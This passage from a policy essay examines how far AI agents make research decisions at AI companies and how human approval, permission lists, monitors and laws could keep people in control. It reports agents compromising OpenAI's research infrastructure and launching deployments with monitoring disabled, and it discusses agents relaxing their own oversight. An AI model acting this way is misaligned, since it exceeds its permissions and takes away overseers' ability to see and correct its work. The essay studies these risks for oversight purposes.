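The statement covers most of the seven decisions, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI knows that people make them. Its staff could sincerely believe they decide which results to pursue even if agents have already discarded most of the results. "People" could also mean a large research team or three executives. Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves far fewer researchers, a handful of people could make the decisions about dangerous capabilities, with few checks on them. A useful record would therefore give the number and roles of the people who decided.

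Anthropic mostly describes what people do better than AI systems. It thinks people are still better at picking out important problems, judging whether to believe a result, and knowing when to abandon an approach. All three skills are directly relevant to choosing which models to keep and deploy, so the company has good reason to leave these judgments to people while they remain better at them. But that advantage may disappear with the next model, which makes it a weaker safeguard than a rule.

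The UK's AI Security Institute also says that people set priorities and judge results, but adds that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects. In those projects, AI systems already have a part in the first decision.

The written rules are clearest about the last steps in deciding which models to keep and deploy. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a 2024 OpenAI statement on its safety practices that major go/no-go decisions remain with senior people, including chief executives, chief scientists, Responsible Scaling Officers, and safety and security committees. Naming an officer makes someone accountable for a bad release, but it reveals much less about which checkpoints the officer never heard about.

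OpenAI's data on chip use provide some evidence that the company can still stop its own research. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and chip use for this kind of training fell sharply. Until August 6, most reinforcement learning on Astra-class models was for testing safety and security improvements.

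This is better evidence than a general assurance, because the pause shows up in the use of expensive chips. But the chip data don't show who ordered the pause or who decided which work could resume. A company could also keep the power to stop training while agents gradually took over choosing between variants.

### Agents that designed every experiment

Anthropic's April 2026 safety project is the best-documented case of agents making research decisions. The question was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor's accuracy were 60% and the strong model's 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

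Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with one another and decided what to try next.

Anthropic concluded that direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played in the project. It seems to use the term to mean choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules. Pistillo and colleagues' definition also includes deciding which experiments to run, and the agents made all of those decisions. So people either kept direction-setting or gave up a large part of it, depending on the definition. A company that reports on direction-setting should report separately who chose the questions and who chose the experiments.

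The scale made it easy to let the agents choose experiments. Every idea got a score that everyone would interpret the same way, so the agents could drop the weaker ideas without asking. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so anyone deciding whether to scale up the winning method would have needed more information than its score.

Most research decisions are smaller than these, and Anthropic has tested whether Claude could make them. It showed various Claude models the work leading up to 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had suggested the better step. The judge chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

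Anthropic picked moments when the researcher could have done better, so the result doesn't show that Claude generally chooses better than people. But it suggests companies will have more and more reason to let agents make these choices. Session logs already contain each suggestion and what happened next, so a company could use them to trace these decisions.

### Does "26% AI-led" include deployment?

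Pistillo and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion in their executive summary. They infer from the rise in AI-led work at Anthropic, from under 1% to 26%, that companies are increasingly handing important decisions to AI, including safety assessments and deployment decisions.

Anthropic's 26% figure for AI-led work doesn't show that AI systems decide on their own which models to deploy. Under Epoch AI's definition, a person still supervises, corrects and approves AI-led work, so a person would have approved any release decision Anthropic rated as AI-led. Anthropic also reported that none of the measured work was fully autonomous, so any deployment decisions in its sample still involved people.

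The figure also doesn't show which tasks AI leads. They could all involve writing code, running experiments and monitoring, with no deployment decisions, or they could include every task in a safety assessment.

The body of the Apollo report contradicts its summary, since Pistillo and colleagues call decision-making the least advanced part of handoff there and state that humans still control consequential go/no-go decisions. They also conclude more modestly from the AI-led rating that people plausibly no longer have to make the detailed decisions on the way to a goal. The definition supports this conclusion much better, because an agent that completes most of a task from a high-level request has to make many small choices.

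The claim about safety assessments is easier to defend if an agent runs the safety tests, interprets them and drafts the risk assessment, and an executive reads the draft and signs the release. The executive has authorized the deployment, but the agent may have determined which facts the executive saw. Anthropic could show how common this is by publishing the rating for each category of work, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend. Readers could then see whether AI leads the assessments, the decisions, both or neither.

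### Asking about each decision

The survey of high-stakes decisions that Chan and colleagues propose would collect this kind of information directly. It covers decisions such as launching or scaling up a training run, dividing compute among teams, and deploying a model. For each decision, or each type of decision, researchers would tick every statement that applied:

- AI drew up the initial options, and people chose among them.
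- AI supplied analysis or summaries of data that informed the decision.
- AI drafted the memo or other documents.
- AI made recommendations that people adopted without much change.
- AI pointed out a risk or concern that changed the decision.

They would then rate how crucial the AI system's involvement was, with room for comments, and describe what oversight people had exercised over it.

Companies should publish the answers separately rather than add up the ticks. An AI system that spots a flaw in a training run and persuades people to delay it has influenced a high-stakes decision, but probably for the better. One that drafts the memo may have had no influence, or it may have left out the strongest argument against the plan.

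The first statement also needs a follow-up question about how many options there were at the start and how many AI had removed. Without it, a manager who picked from three variants that an agent had narrowed down from 40 would tick the same box as one who picked from all 40.

Chan and colleagues suggest building the survey into existing approvals, such as the sign-off for a training run. People would then answer while they still remembered the decision. But a decision that needs no approval would never trigger the survey. For example, if an agent discards 30 checkpoints overnight, the person who signs off the next training run may not know that those checkpoints existed.

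Respondents may also play down AI's part to protect their reputations. A manager may not want to report that an agent recommended every choice. Others may not know how much AI contributed, for example because a colleague used it to write the memo. Comparing a sample of the answers with the documents' editing histories would catch some of these errors.

The survey wouldn't show whether the decisions were good. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI's involvement leads to poor decisions, heavy involvement may do little to speed up research. A company could check by recording what each decision was meant to achieve and comparing that with the result a few months later.

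### What agents have permission to do

A permission list sets out which decisions agents may make, unlike a survey of decisions people have already made. Chan and colleagues propose a list in which a company would state what human approval an agent needs for each kind of action, such as modifying production code, starting training runs, deploying models, and using sensitive systems or data. The company would also record notable exceptions.

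To show who selects variants, the list would also have to cover deleting checkpoints and changing the tests that score them. A list for the sparse-attention team might look like this:

| Action by an agent | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Run an experiment of up to 1,000 chip-hours | None |
| Run a larger experiment | Project leader |
| Delete a checkpoint | None |
| Change the tests that score variants | Project leader |
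| Change the core training recipe | Two senior researchers |
| Deploy a model internally | Named safety officer |

The list looks strict about the most important steps, but it lets agents delete checkpoints freely, and nobody can later choose a deleted checkpoint. The team could fix this cheaply by having agents archive checkpoints for a month instead of deleting them.

The limit on each experiment is also easy to get around, even by accident. An agent that runs 50 experiments of 900 chip-hours each uses 45,000 chip-hours without asking anyone. The limit should therefore apply to the agent's total use as well as to each experiment.

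Such a list should be fairly easy to compile, because a company that uses agents already has to decide what they can access. Choosing the right level of detail is harder. A list that names a company's own systems is precise, but it is difficult to compare with another company's and might help an attacker find weak points. A broad statement such as "agents cannot change production code on their own" is safer to publish, but it leaves out the early decisions, in which agents probably have the most freedom.

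Chan and colleagues also note that permissions don't reflect how reliable an agent is. If an agent almost never makes mistakes when it restarts crashed runs, letting it do so without approval may be sensible. A longer list of permissions can therefore mean that a company has become careless, or that its agents have proved more reliable. Distinguishing the two requires data on how often the agents' actions cause problems.

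### Compute that agents can spend freely

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how much compute agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, along with their access to training runs and tests, since an agent with good ideas can do little with them without compute. They cite an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown for the view that compute is a severe limit. If the most brilliant people in the world all worked at one AI company with a hundredth of its current compute, they would probably make less progress than the company does now.

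The proposal draws on work by RAND, an American research organisation. Its October 2026 perspective, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, considers how much oversight a research agent needs. According to Pistillo and colleagues, RAND says this depends partly on how autonomous the agent is. They also cite RAND in support of tracking what an agent can access and do without approval.

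Pistillo and colleagues plot autonomy against resources and permissions, and consider the risk highest where both are high. They contrast an agent told to make code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new kinds of model. The first can affect how efficiently a model runs, while the second could influence how the company trains and tests its next model. Under this approach, a highly autonomous agent with ten chips might need less oversight than a more closely directed one that can alter the company's main tests.

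To measure how much discretion AI agents have, a company would have to record the instructions behind each job as well as who launched it. Suppose a researcher gives one agent 10,000 chip-hours to compare five named variants, and gives another the same amount to find a better attention method. Launch logs would show 10,000 chip-hours of experiments for each agent, but only the second agent chooses what to test. The company would have to report these two kinds of use separately.

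The limit for a single agent can also be misleading. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents could use ten chip-hours a day as it liked, together they could use 300,000 chip-hours a day, enough to run 12,500 chips around the clock. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the measure to cover groups of agents that can coordinate.

Companies could report both how much agents may spend and how much they do spend. A high limit would show how much freedom agents have, even if they rarely approach it. Rising spending under a fixed limit would show that agents were making more of the choices, even though the company's rules hadn't changed.

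### Decisions reserved for people

A permission list can change whenever a company starts to trust its agents more. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to state which decisions they will keep in human hands however capable agents become. Their suggestions for a list of consequential decisions include:

- approving expensive training runs and scaling up experiments
- using a checkpoint as the basis for further development
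- deploying a model internally or externally
- pausing or delaying work because of a risk assessment
- weakening the oversight of agents
- retiring or replacing a model

This covers most of the seven selection decisions and adds oversight of agents, which Epoch AI's list of research tasks leaves out. An agent that can relax its own monitoring could make other decisions without anyone noticing.

Companies have not published a list of the decisions that require human approval. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but it has not yet said which ones.

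A company could not sensibly have people make every choice. If a project chooses between checkpoints 500 times and each choice takes a person 20 minutes, the reviews alone would take more than four 40-hour weeks. The company could instead have people make the choices that affect the main model and let agents make the rest on copies that people can discard.

Shutting down an agent or a training run is a harder case. Pistillo and colleagues give it as an example of a decision a company might reserve for people. But they describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. Letting an automated monitor stop the run could have prevented most of that delay. A better rule might let monitors stop a run but require a person to restart it, though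 a misaligned monitor could then keep stopping useful safety experiments.

### When an agent decides anyway

As their last measure, Pistillo and colleagues propose describing every case in which an agent made a decision that the company had reserved for people. An agent might do this deliberately or because it misunderstood its instructions.

Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's October 2026 report that agents had launched deployments with monitoring disabled. If OpenAI had adopted the list above, this would have been a breach, because the list leaves decisions to weaken oversight to people.

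The number of breaches a company reports depends partly on how many kinds of decision it reserves for people. A company that reserves only the final release can report only one kind of breach, while one that reserves 20 kinds of decision may report more breaches and still have better control. A count of zero could also mean that nobody checked. Companies should therefore publish the list of reserved decisions next to the number of breaches and explain how they look for breaches.

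A breach report should also cover the consequences of the breach. If an agent continues training from a checkpoint that people had rejected, the team might discover this only after building three more variants on it. Stopping the agent would not remove those variants, so the report would need to name every model descended from the checkpoint, and someone would have to decide whether to keep them.

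## Whether human approval is still a real choice

AI agents can in effect make a company's important decisions even if the company reserves all of those decisions for people and the agents always follow that rule. This happens when the person who signs knows only what an agent has reported and accepts whatever it recommends. A signed release form doesn't show whether the person weighed the alternatives for a week or agreed within a minute.

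### The right to decide and control of the outcome

Economists described this problem long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever projects the divisions send them.

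In Aghion and Tirole's model, whether a superior with the right to decide actually makes the decision depends on what they know. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects, at least one of which would do serious damage, and each may or may not find out what the projects are worth. If the superior finds out, they pick the best project and don't need the subordinate's advice. Otherwise, they could still overrule the subordinate but might pick a damaging project, so accepting the recommendation is the better bet as long as the two want roughly similar things.

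Let *E* be the probability that the superior finds out, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. The best project is worth *B* to the superior, and the subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction *α* of that on average. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, the superior can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Suppose a research director has time to study one proposal in five (*E* = 0.2), agents work out the answer 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9), and the option they prefer gives the director 80% of the best value (*α* = 0.8). The director gets 78% of the maximum on average. A director who refused to approve anything without studying it would get only 20%. But although the director signs every approval, the agents settle 72% of the decisions and the director settles 20%. In the other 8%, nobody knows enough to act.

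Rubber-stamping can therefore be a sensible use of limited time. Aghion and Tirole expect more of it when a superior oversees many subordinates and when decisions are urgent, and both conditions apply to a researcher who runs 20 agents. In one of their examples, an outside member of a thesis jury gets involved only after the thesis is finished, and then usually has to accept it.

The model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project does the superior some good, even if another would do more. That fits an employee who wants an easier job or a better career, but it may not hold for AI. A misaligned agent might prefer a project that does harm, and approving its proposals without looking would then be unwise. The model also predicts that a subordinate with very different aims may pass on less information, because a well-informed superior would overrule it.

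### Choosing one of the last four

Agents can also gain real authority without recommending anything, by deciding which options a person sees. Suppose agents produce 1,000 variants of sparse attention, discard 996, and give a researcher the remaining four. The researcher studies all four carefully and picks one, and the project's records show a human decision.

Information theory gives a way to measure the researcher's share of a selection. One bit is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities, so choosing one of *N* equally likely variants takes log₂(*N*) bits. Choosing one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. If an AI system cuts the 1,000 variants to four and the researcher picks one of those, the AI system supplies about 8 bits and the researcher supplies 2, or about a fifth of the selection.

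| Variants on the shortlist | Bits supplied by agents | Bits supplied by the person | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 32 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 250 | 2 | 8 | 80% |

The researcher would have to compare about 32 variants to supply half of the selection. A recommendation from the agents reduces the researcher's share further. If the agents mark one of the four variants as best, and the researcher takes it nine times out of ten and otherwise picks evenly among the other three, the researcher supplies about 0.6 bits, or 6% of the selection.

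Bits measure how far a choice narrows the field, not how much the choice matters. If 900 of the variants crashed during training, any rule would have dropped them, so the real choice was among the other 100 and the researcher's share is 30%. The last four might also differ in something serious, such as how often they cheat on tests, while most of the others differed only in minor settings. And if the researcher wrote the rule that the agents used to discard the 996, some of the 8 bits credited to the agents belong to the researcher.

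### Fifty analysts and a coin

Experts may follow an agent's lead even when they have the data and can decide for themselves. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 Anthropic study, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of working out what causes what) to analyse data with a coding agent and advise a client. About 65% had a postgraduate degree or more than six years' experience, according to a 2026 Chinese article on the study, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*.

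The client was a fictional farming cooperative that had to decide whether to expand or discontinue a subsidised advice service. About 40% of its members had signed up. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3–4%, but it hadn't defined productivity. The analysts had to make four choices before they could give an answer:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
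- whether to compare how farms changed after enrolling in the service, or compare enrolled and non-enrolled farms directly with statistical adjustments
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

Both options were defensible each time, but the choice between them could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to take it across the board's threshold.

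For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, and the work took about an hour. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, though only after the first 17 participants had started.

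On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose their agent's favoured option 86% of the time. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50%. Because coin flips decided which option each agent favoured, analysts whose agents favoured the other option served as a control group. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it. If nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, the coin flips determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured, and they agreed with the agent half the time by chance.

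Among analysts who had already taken a side, about 60% switched when the agent argued for the other side, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed with them. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably protect people.

The agent had much less direct effect on the final recommendation. Its support made an option only 17 points more popular, which was not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. The results suggest that the analysts judged the final question themselves, but used an estimate that the agent had already shaped.

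Afterwards, the analysts correctly remembered most of their choices, and over half felt that they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Staff surveyed about AI's role in high-stakes decisions could likewise answer sincerely but leave out most of that role.

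People also underestimate other outside influences on their judgment. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

Another 11 analysts did the farming task without AI. Of their analyses, 55% had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with AI, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for analysts using AI. According to 新智元, these 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in other ways, and the 55% represents only six people. If the difference is real, an analyst working with an agent may produce a sounder analysis but give up much of the control over its direction.

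### From a farming cooperative to a model release

The experiment measured deference when neither option was wrong. An analyst with no strong view on how to weight farms loses little by taking the agent's suggestion. A manager would probably resist much harder if an agent recommended releasing a model that had failed a safety test. Releasing a major model also takes longer than an hour and usually involves several people who are accountable for the result.

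Other differences could make deference worse at an AI company. The analysts had the data and could rerun any calculation, whereas an executive who approves a model may see only a summary of tests that other people or agents ran, and is therefore closer to Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior.

The leans also cancelled out across the experiment, because separate coin flips set them for each analyst's agent. Employees of an AI company may all use the same model, with the same default leans. If every agent in the experiment had favoured the same option, about 43 of the 50 analysts would have chosen it, and a reader could easily have mistaken this for expert consensus. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that such false consensus could damage independent safety review. If all five members of a release committee have consulted the same model, the committee may have far fewer than five independent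 opinions.

The experiment is most relevant to the choices that precede a release decision. Somebody has to choose which tests count and how much weight to give each one before anyone can judge whether a model is safe enough. These choices resemble the ones made by coin flip in the experiment. There is much less evidence that an agent could persuade an executive to approve a release by arguing for it directly.

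### Counting overrides

A company could calculate from its approval records how often people override agents' recommendations, but a low rate is hard to interpret. Suppose two managers each reject two proposals out of 100, an override rate of 2%. The first manager's agents made two bad proposals, and the manager caught both. The second manager's agents made 20, and the manager caught two.

The override rate should also fall as models improve. In Anthropic's test on research sessions that had gone wrong, the judge usually preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's, so overriding the model would often have been a mistake. A high rate can be misleading too if people mostly reject small things, such as the wording of a memo, and approve the large ones.

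The company would learn more by asking people to choose before they see the recommendation, then counting how often they change their choice. Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest asking first as a remedy, along with having the agent present the strongest case for each side.

Some people will change their minds because the agent has made a good argument. To find out whether changing their minds leads to better decisions, the company could withhold the recommendation for a random half of similar decisions and compare the results. This would need a lot of similar decisions, so it would work better for choices between checkpoints than for the few major releases a company makes in a year.

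### Proposals with planted flaws

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the company deliberately create flawed proposals for decisions it has reserved for people, and report the share that people reject. The result wouldn't depend on how good the agents' real proposals are. American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons on their live X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose true results only the tester knows.

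A manager who rejected every proposal would get a perfect score for catching planted flaws, so the company would also have to report how often people reject sound proposals. People are more careful when they suspect a test, which makes the score too high. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than real ones, because they only include flaws that someone has already thought of.

Major decisions are also rare, so the score would be based on very few cases. If a release committee rejected all five planted proposals it received in a year, its true rejection rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

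A committee could reliably get a perfect score by rejecting every bad proposal and still let agents choose among the acceptable ones. The analysts likewise had no flaw to catch, because every option their agents favoured was defensible. The same is probably true of most choices between promising variants.

### Shortlists and time per decision

A record of every variant and of who or what rejected it would supply the numbers for the calculation in bits, but the result would depend on what counts as a candidate. If agents train each of 100 variants with ten random seeds, and each run counts as a candidate, there are 1,000 candidates instead of 100. A person who picks one from a shortlist of four then supplies 20% of the selection instead of 30%, although the extra runs add no new ideas.

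A shortlist also needs more than one serious option. If three of the four variants are clearly worse than the fourth, the person has no real choice, even though the record would show four variants.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests instructing agents to state their analytical choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to say how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. An agent that shortlists variants could show which ones would have made the list if the tests had been weighted differently. The researcher could then see whether the shortlist depended on a debatable choice.

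Time spent per decision can show that a review was inadequate, but it can't show that one was thorough. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word risk assessment takes 40 minutes to read, so someone who approves it three minutes after first opening it has not read it all. Someone who approves it after an hour may have read every word or left it open during a meeting. The analysts worked on their task for a median of 65 minutes and still mostly adopted the agent's position. A quick approval can also be sound if the person has followed the project for months.

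### Fifty transcripts a week

Companies have published more about how they check agents' behaviour than about how people approve decisions. Each week at Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, or one or two in a thousand, as potentially harmful. After other automated steps filter and summarise them, people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from these figures that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million. The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's reports imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' runs were sent to people for review.

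AI systems therefore draw up the shortlist here too, and the safety reviewers are unlikely to see a problem that the monitors miss. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent transcripts to test the monitors at both companies. Neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Anthropic says it did not evaluate the human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

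Reviewers could also fall behind in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to read, they would need almost two years at 50 a week, although a company could presumably assign more staff.

The one-in-a-million figure understates how much of agents' work people see, because it counts only dedicated safety review. Researchers also read agents' output as they work, and The Next Web reports that engineers at Anthropic review so much of Claude's code that review has become a bottleneck. The proportion also depends on how many transcripts agents produce, so it would halve if they produced twice as many and people still read 50.

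Checking agents' conduct is also different from choosing variants. A safety reviewer looks for signs that an agent has lied, broken a restriction or sabotaged an experiment. An agent that honestly tests 1,000 variants and drops 996 has followed its instructions, so the reviewer has nothing to flag. Anthropic's staff could read every transcript and still leave most of the selection to agents.

Conversely, people could choose every variant that goes into the main model by comparing test results, without reading any transcripts. Someone would still need to check the agents' conduct, because the choice would mean little if an agent had falsified the results.

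## Who checks the figures and what companies must report

Planted flaws and approval records can show whether people still make real choices, but a company that runs these checks itself can keep a bad result private. Almost every published figure on AI R&D automation comes from the company it describes. Pistillo and colleagues note that these disclosures are voluntary and sporadic and that each company uses its own metrics.

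### Reasons to exaggerate and to understate

A company that sells AI agents benefits from showing that its own researchers rely on them. High automation figures can also attract investors and recruits. But regulators may see them as a sign that people are losing control of the research, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

A company that runs a trial comparing AI alone with people using AI has some reason to withhold the result, whichever side wins. A clear win for people using AI could undermine the company's marketing of autonomous agents, and a clear win for AI alone could alarm the public about unemployment or runaway AI progress.

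Companies also choose when to measure. Suppose AI leads exactly 30% of the work at two companies every month, but each month's estimate is typically off by five points. If both measure for six months, and one publishes its highest estimate and the other its lowest, they will report about 36% and 24% on average, without either making up a number. Fixed reporting dates would remove most of this gap.

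Fixed dates wouldn't help if the companies sorted tasks differently or had different rules for crediting work to AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect some of the data, such as staff survey responses, using the same method at every company.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Chan and colleagues rate how sensitive each of their 14 metrics is. They recommend some for confidential reporting to governments and others for outsiders to estimate from public sources, but they don't list which ones companies should publish.

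| Sensitivity | Metrics | Report to governments in confidence | Outsiders could estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | AI R&D evaluations, staff views | | |
| Low to moderate | Comparison trials, oversight red-teaming, misalignment evaluations, compute efficiency, time allocation | | |
| Moderate | Capital share | Capital share | |
| Moderate to high | Oversight retrospectives, subversion incidents, headcount, permission lists | Subversion incidents | Headcount |
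| High | High-stakes decisions, compute distribution | High-stakes decisions, compute distribution | Compute distribution |

The metrics in the first row are the easiest to publish, and companies already release many benchmark results and some staff surveys. Outside estimates of compute are rougher. They can draw on a company's spending but can't show in detail what the chips were used for. Many leading companies also stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024.

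The survey of high-stakes decisions is one of the few metrics that would show who chooses between model variants, and it is also among the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could combine confidential answers into industry-wide totals. But if AI effectively made 5% of the major decisions at four companies and 80% at a fifth, the average would be 20%, and the public wouldn't know that one company had handed most of its major decisions to AI. Averages also protect secrets poorly when there are few companies. If there were only two, each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own figure.

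### What the law requires

Existing laws deal with the risks of using AI inside a company but mostly don't require companies to report figures on how much of their research AI does. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Would it show who selects model variants? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if the company chooses to describe this |
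| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Only if the company chooses to describe this |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Only if auditors examine these decisions |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025, voluntary | Probably not |
| California agency's recommendations | Published November 2026, not law | Partly, if companies report on each type of decision |
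| California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Introduced December 7, 2026 | No |
| Whitesides bill in Congress | Introduced August 2026 | Only if monitoring covers individual decisions |
| FRONTIER Act in Congress | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Only if the required frameworks cover these decisions |
| Apollo Research's federal standard | Proposal, November 2026 | Yes for major decisions, but not for most early ones |

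SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing serious risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Companies must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

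A company could meet all of these requirements without publishing a single figure on automation. For example, it could explain that monitors check its agents and that a committee approves releases, but not say who chooses the starting checkpoints for training runs. However, voluntary promises are more valuable because the company must follow its framework. If the framework said that only people may choose the starting checkpoint for a core training run, letting an agent choose it could break the law.

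New York's law also requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company might have to file a report if an agent released a dangerous model without permission, but would not have to report an agent routinely discarding variants.

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 and is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could ask to see approval records that a company would not publish.

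Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to share safety and security reports on individual models with the EU's AI Office. Pistillo and colleagues note that model reports generally don't cover how a company organises its research or how much of that research AI agents do.

### California's proposals

California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in November, after Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. Its recommendations include independent testing throughout training and deployment, and powers for emergency shutdown and for capping recursive self-improvement, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

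Pistillo and colleagues report that the agency also recommended mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels. This would make companies easier to compare, although each might still rate its own work generously. A separate rating for "choosing which checkpoint to continue" would reveal much more about selection decisions than a single percentage for the whole company, but it wouldn't show how carefully people checked the choices they approved.

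The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Under that definition, a company could let agents do everything except one final approval and say it had no recursive self-improvement to report.

The recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). On December 7, state lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

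One new bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act from California state senator Josh Becker, would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much compute goes to safety and how much to making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of compute that companies devote to self-improvement, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies, which Becker did not name.

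Enforcing the waiting period would require a record of when each model entered internal use. That record would document one of the seven selection decisions in a model's lifecycle, but it might not show who made the decision. The monthly compute figures wouldn't show whether people or agents chose the experiments.

### Proposals in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require companies to write safety frameworks, as California does, and would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. It is also meant to set up independent verification organisations. In November, Pistillo and colleagues still listed it as a proposed law, and concluded that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require specific information about handoff.

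Representative George Whitesides introduced a bipartisan bill in August to monitor self-improving AI systems. Monitoring could range from measuring compute to recording individual decisions, but only records of individual decisions would show who chooses between variants.

Apollo Research's proposal deals with decisions most directly. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force that would quickly write a reporting standard. Companies would report confidentially to the government, include the information in reports that state laws already require, or both. Outside organisations or government assessors would then check the reports.

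The standard would include the lists of reserved decisions and the tests with planted flaws that Pistillo and colleagues propose. It would therefore show whether people still made the major choices, but would reveal less about the hundreds of small choices leading up to them.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator working inside the company could also examine the small choices leading up to a major decision. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the AI-led share.

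These evaluators could pick a deployed model at random, trace it back through its checkpoints and ask who chose each one. Sampling decisions this way would let them estimate an upper limit on the share made by agents, which a company's general assurance that "people decide" does not. If people had made all 50 decisions in a random sample, the evaluators could be 95% confident that agents made no more than about 6% of such decisions.

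GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment. Permissions would show which variants agents may discard, but evaluators who covered only these areas might never check who actually chose between the variants. GovAI also recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

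Evaluators who depend on a company for access or money may hesitate to criticise it. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter meant to limit this problem. Under its conditions, evaluators would keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depended on their findings. AI companies could not own or govern them or have other significant business with them. Each company would host several organisations and let them disclose their disagreements.

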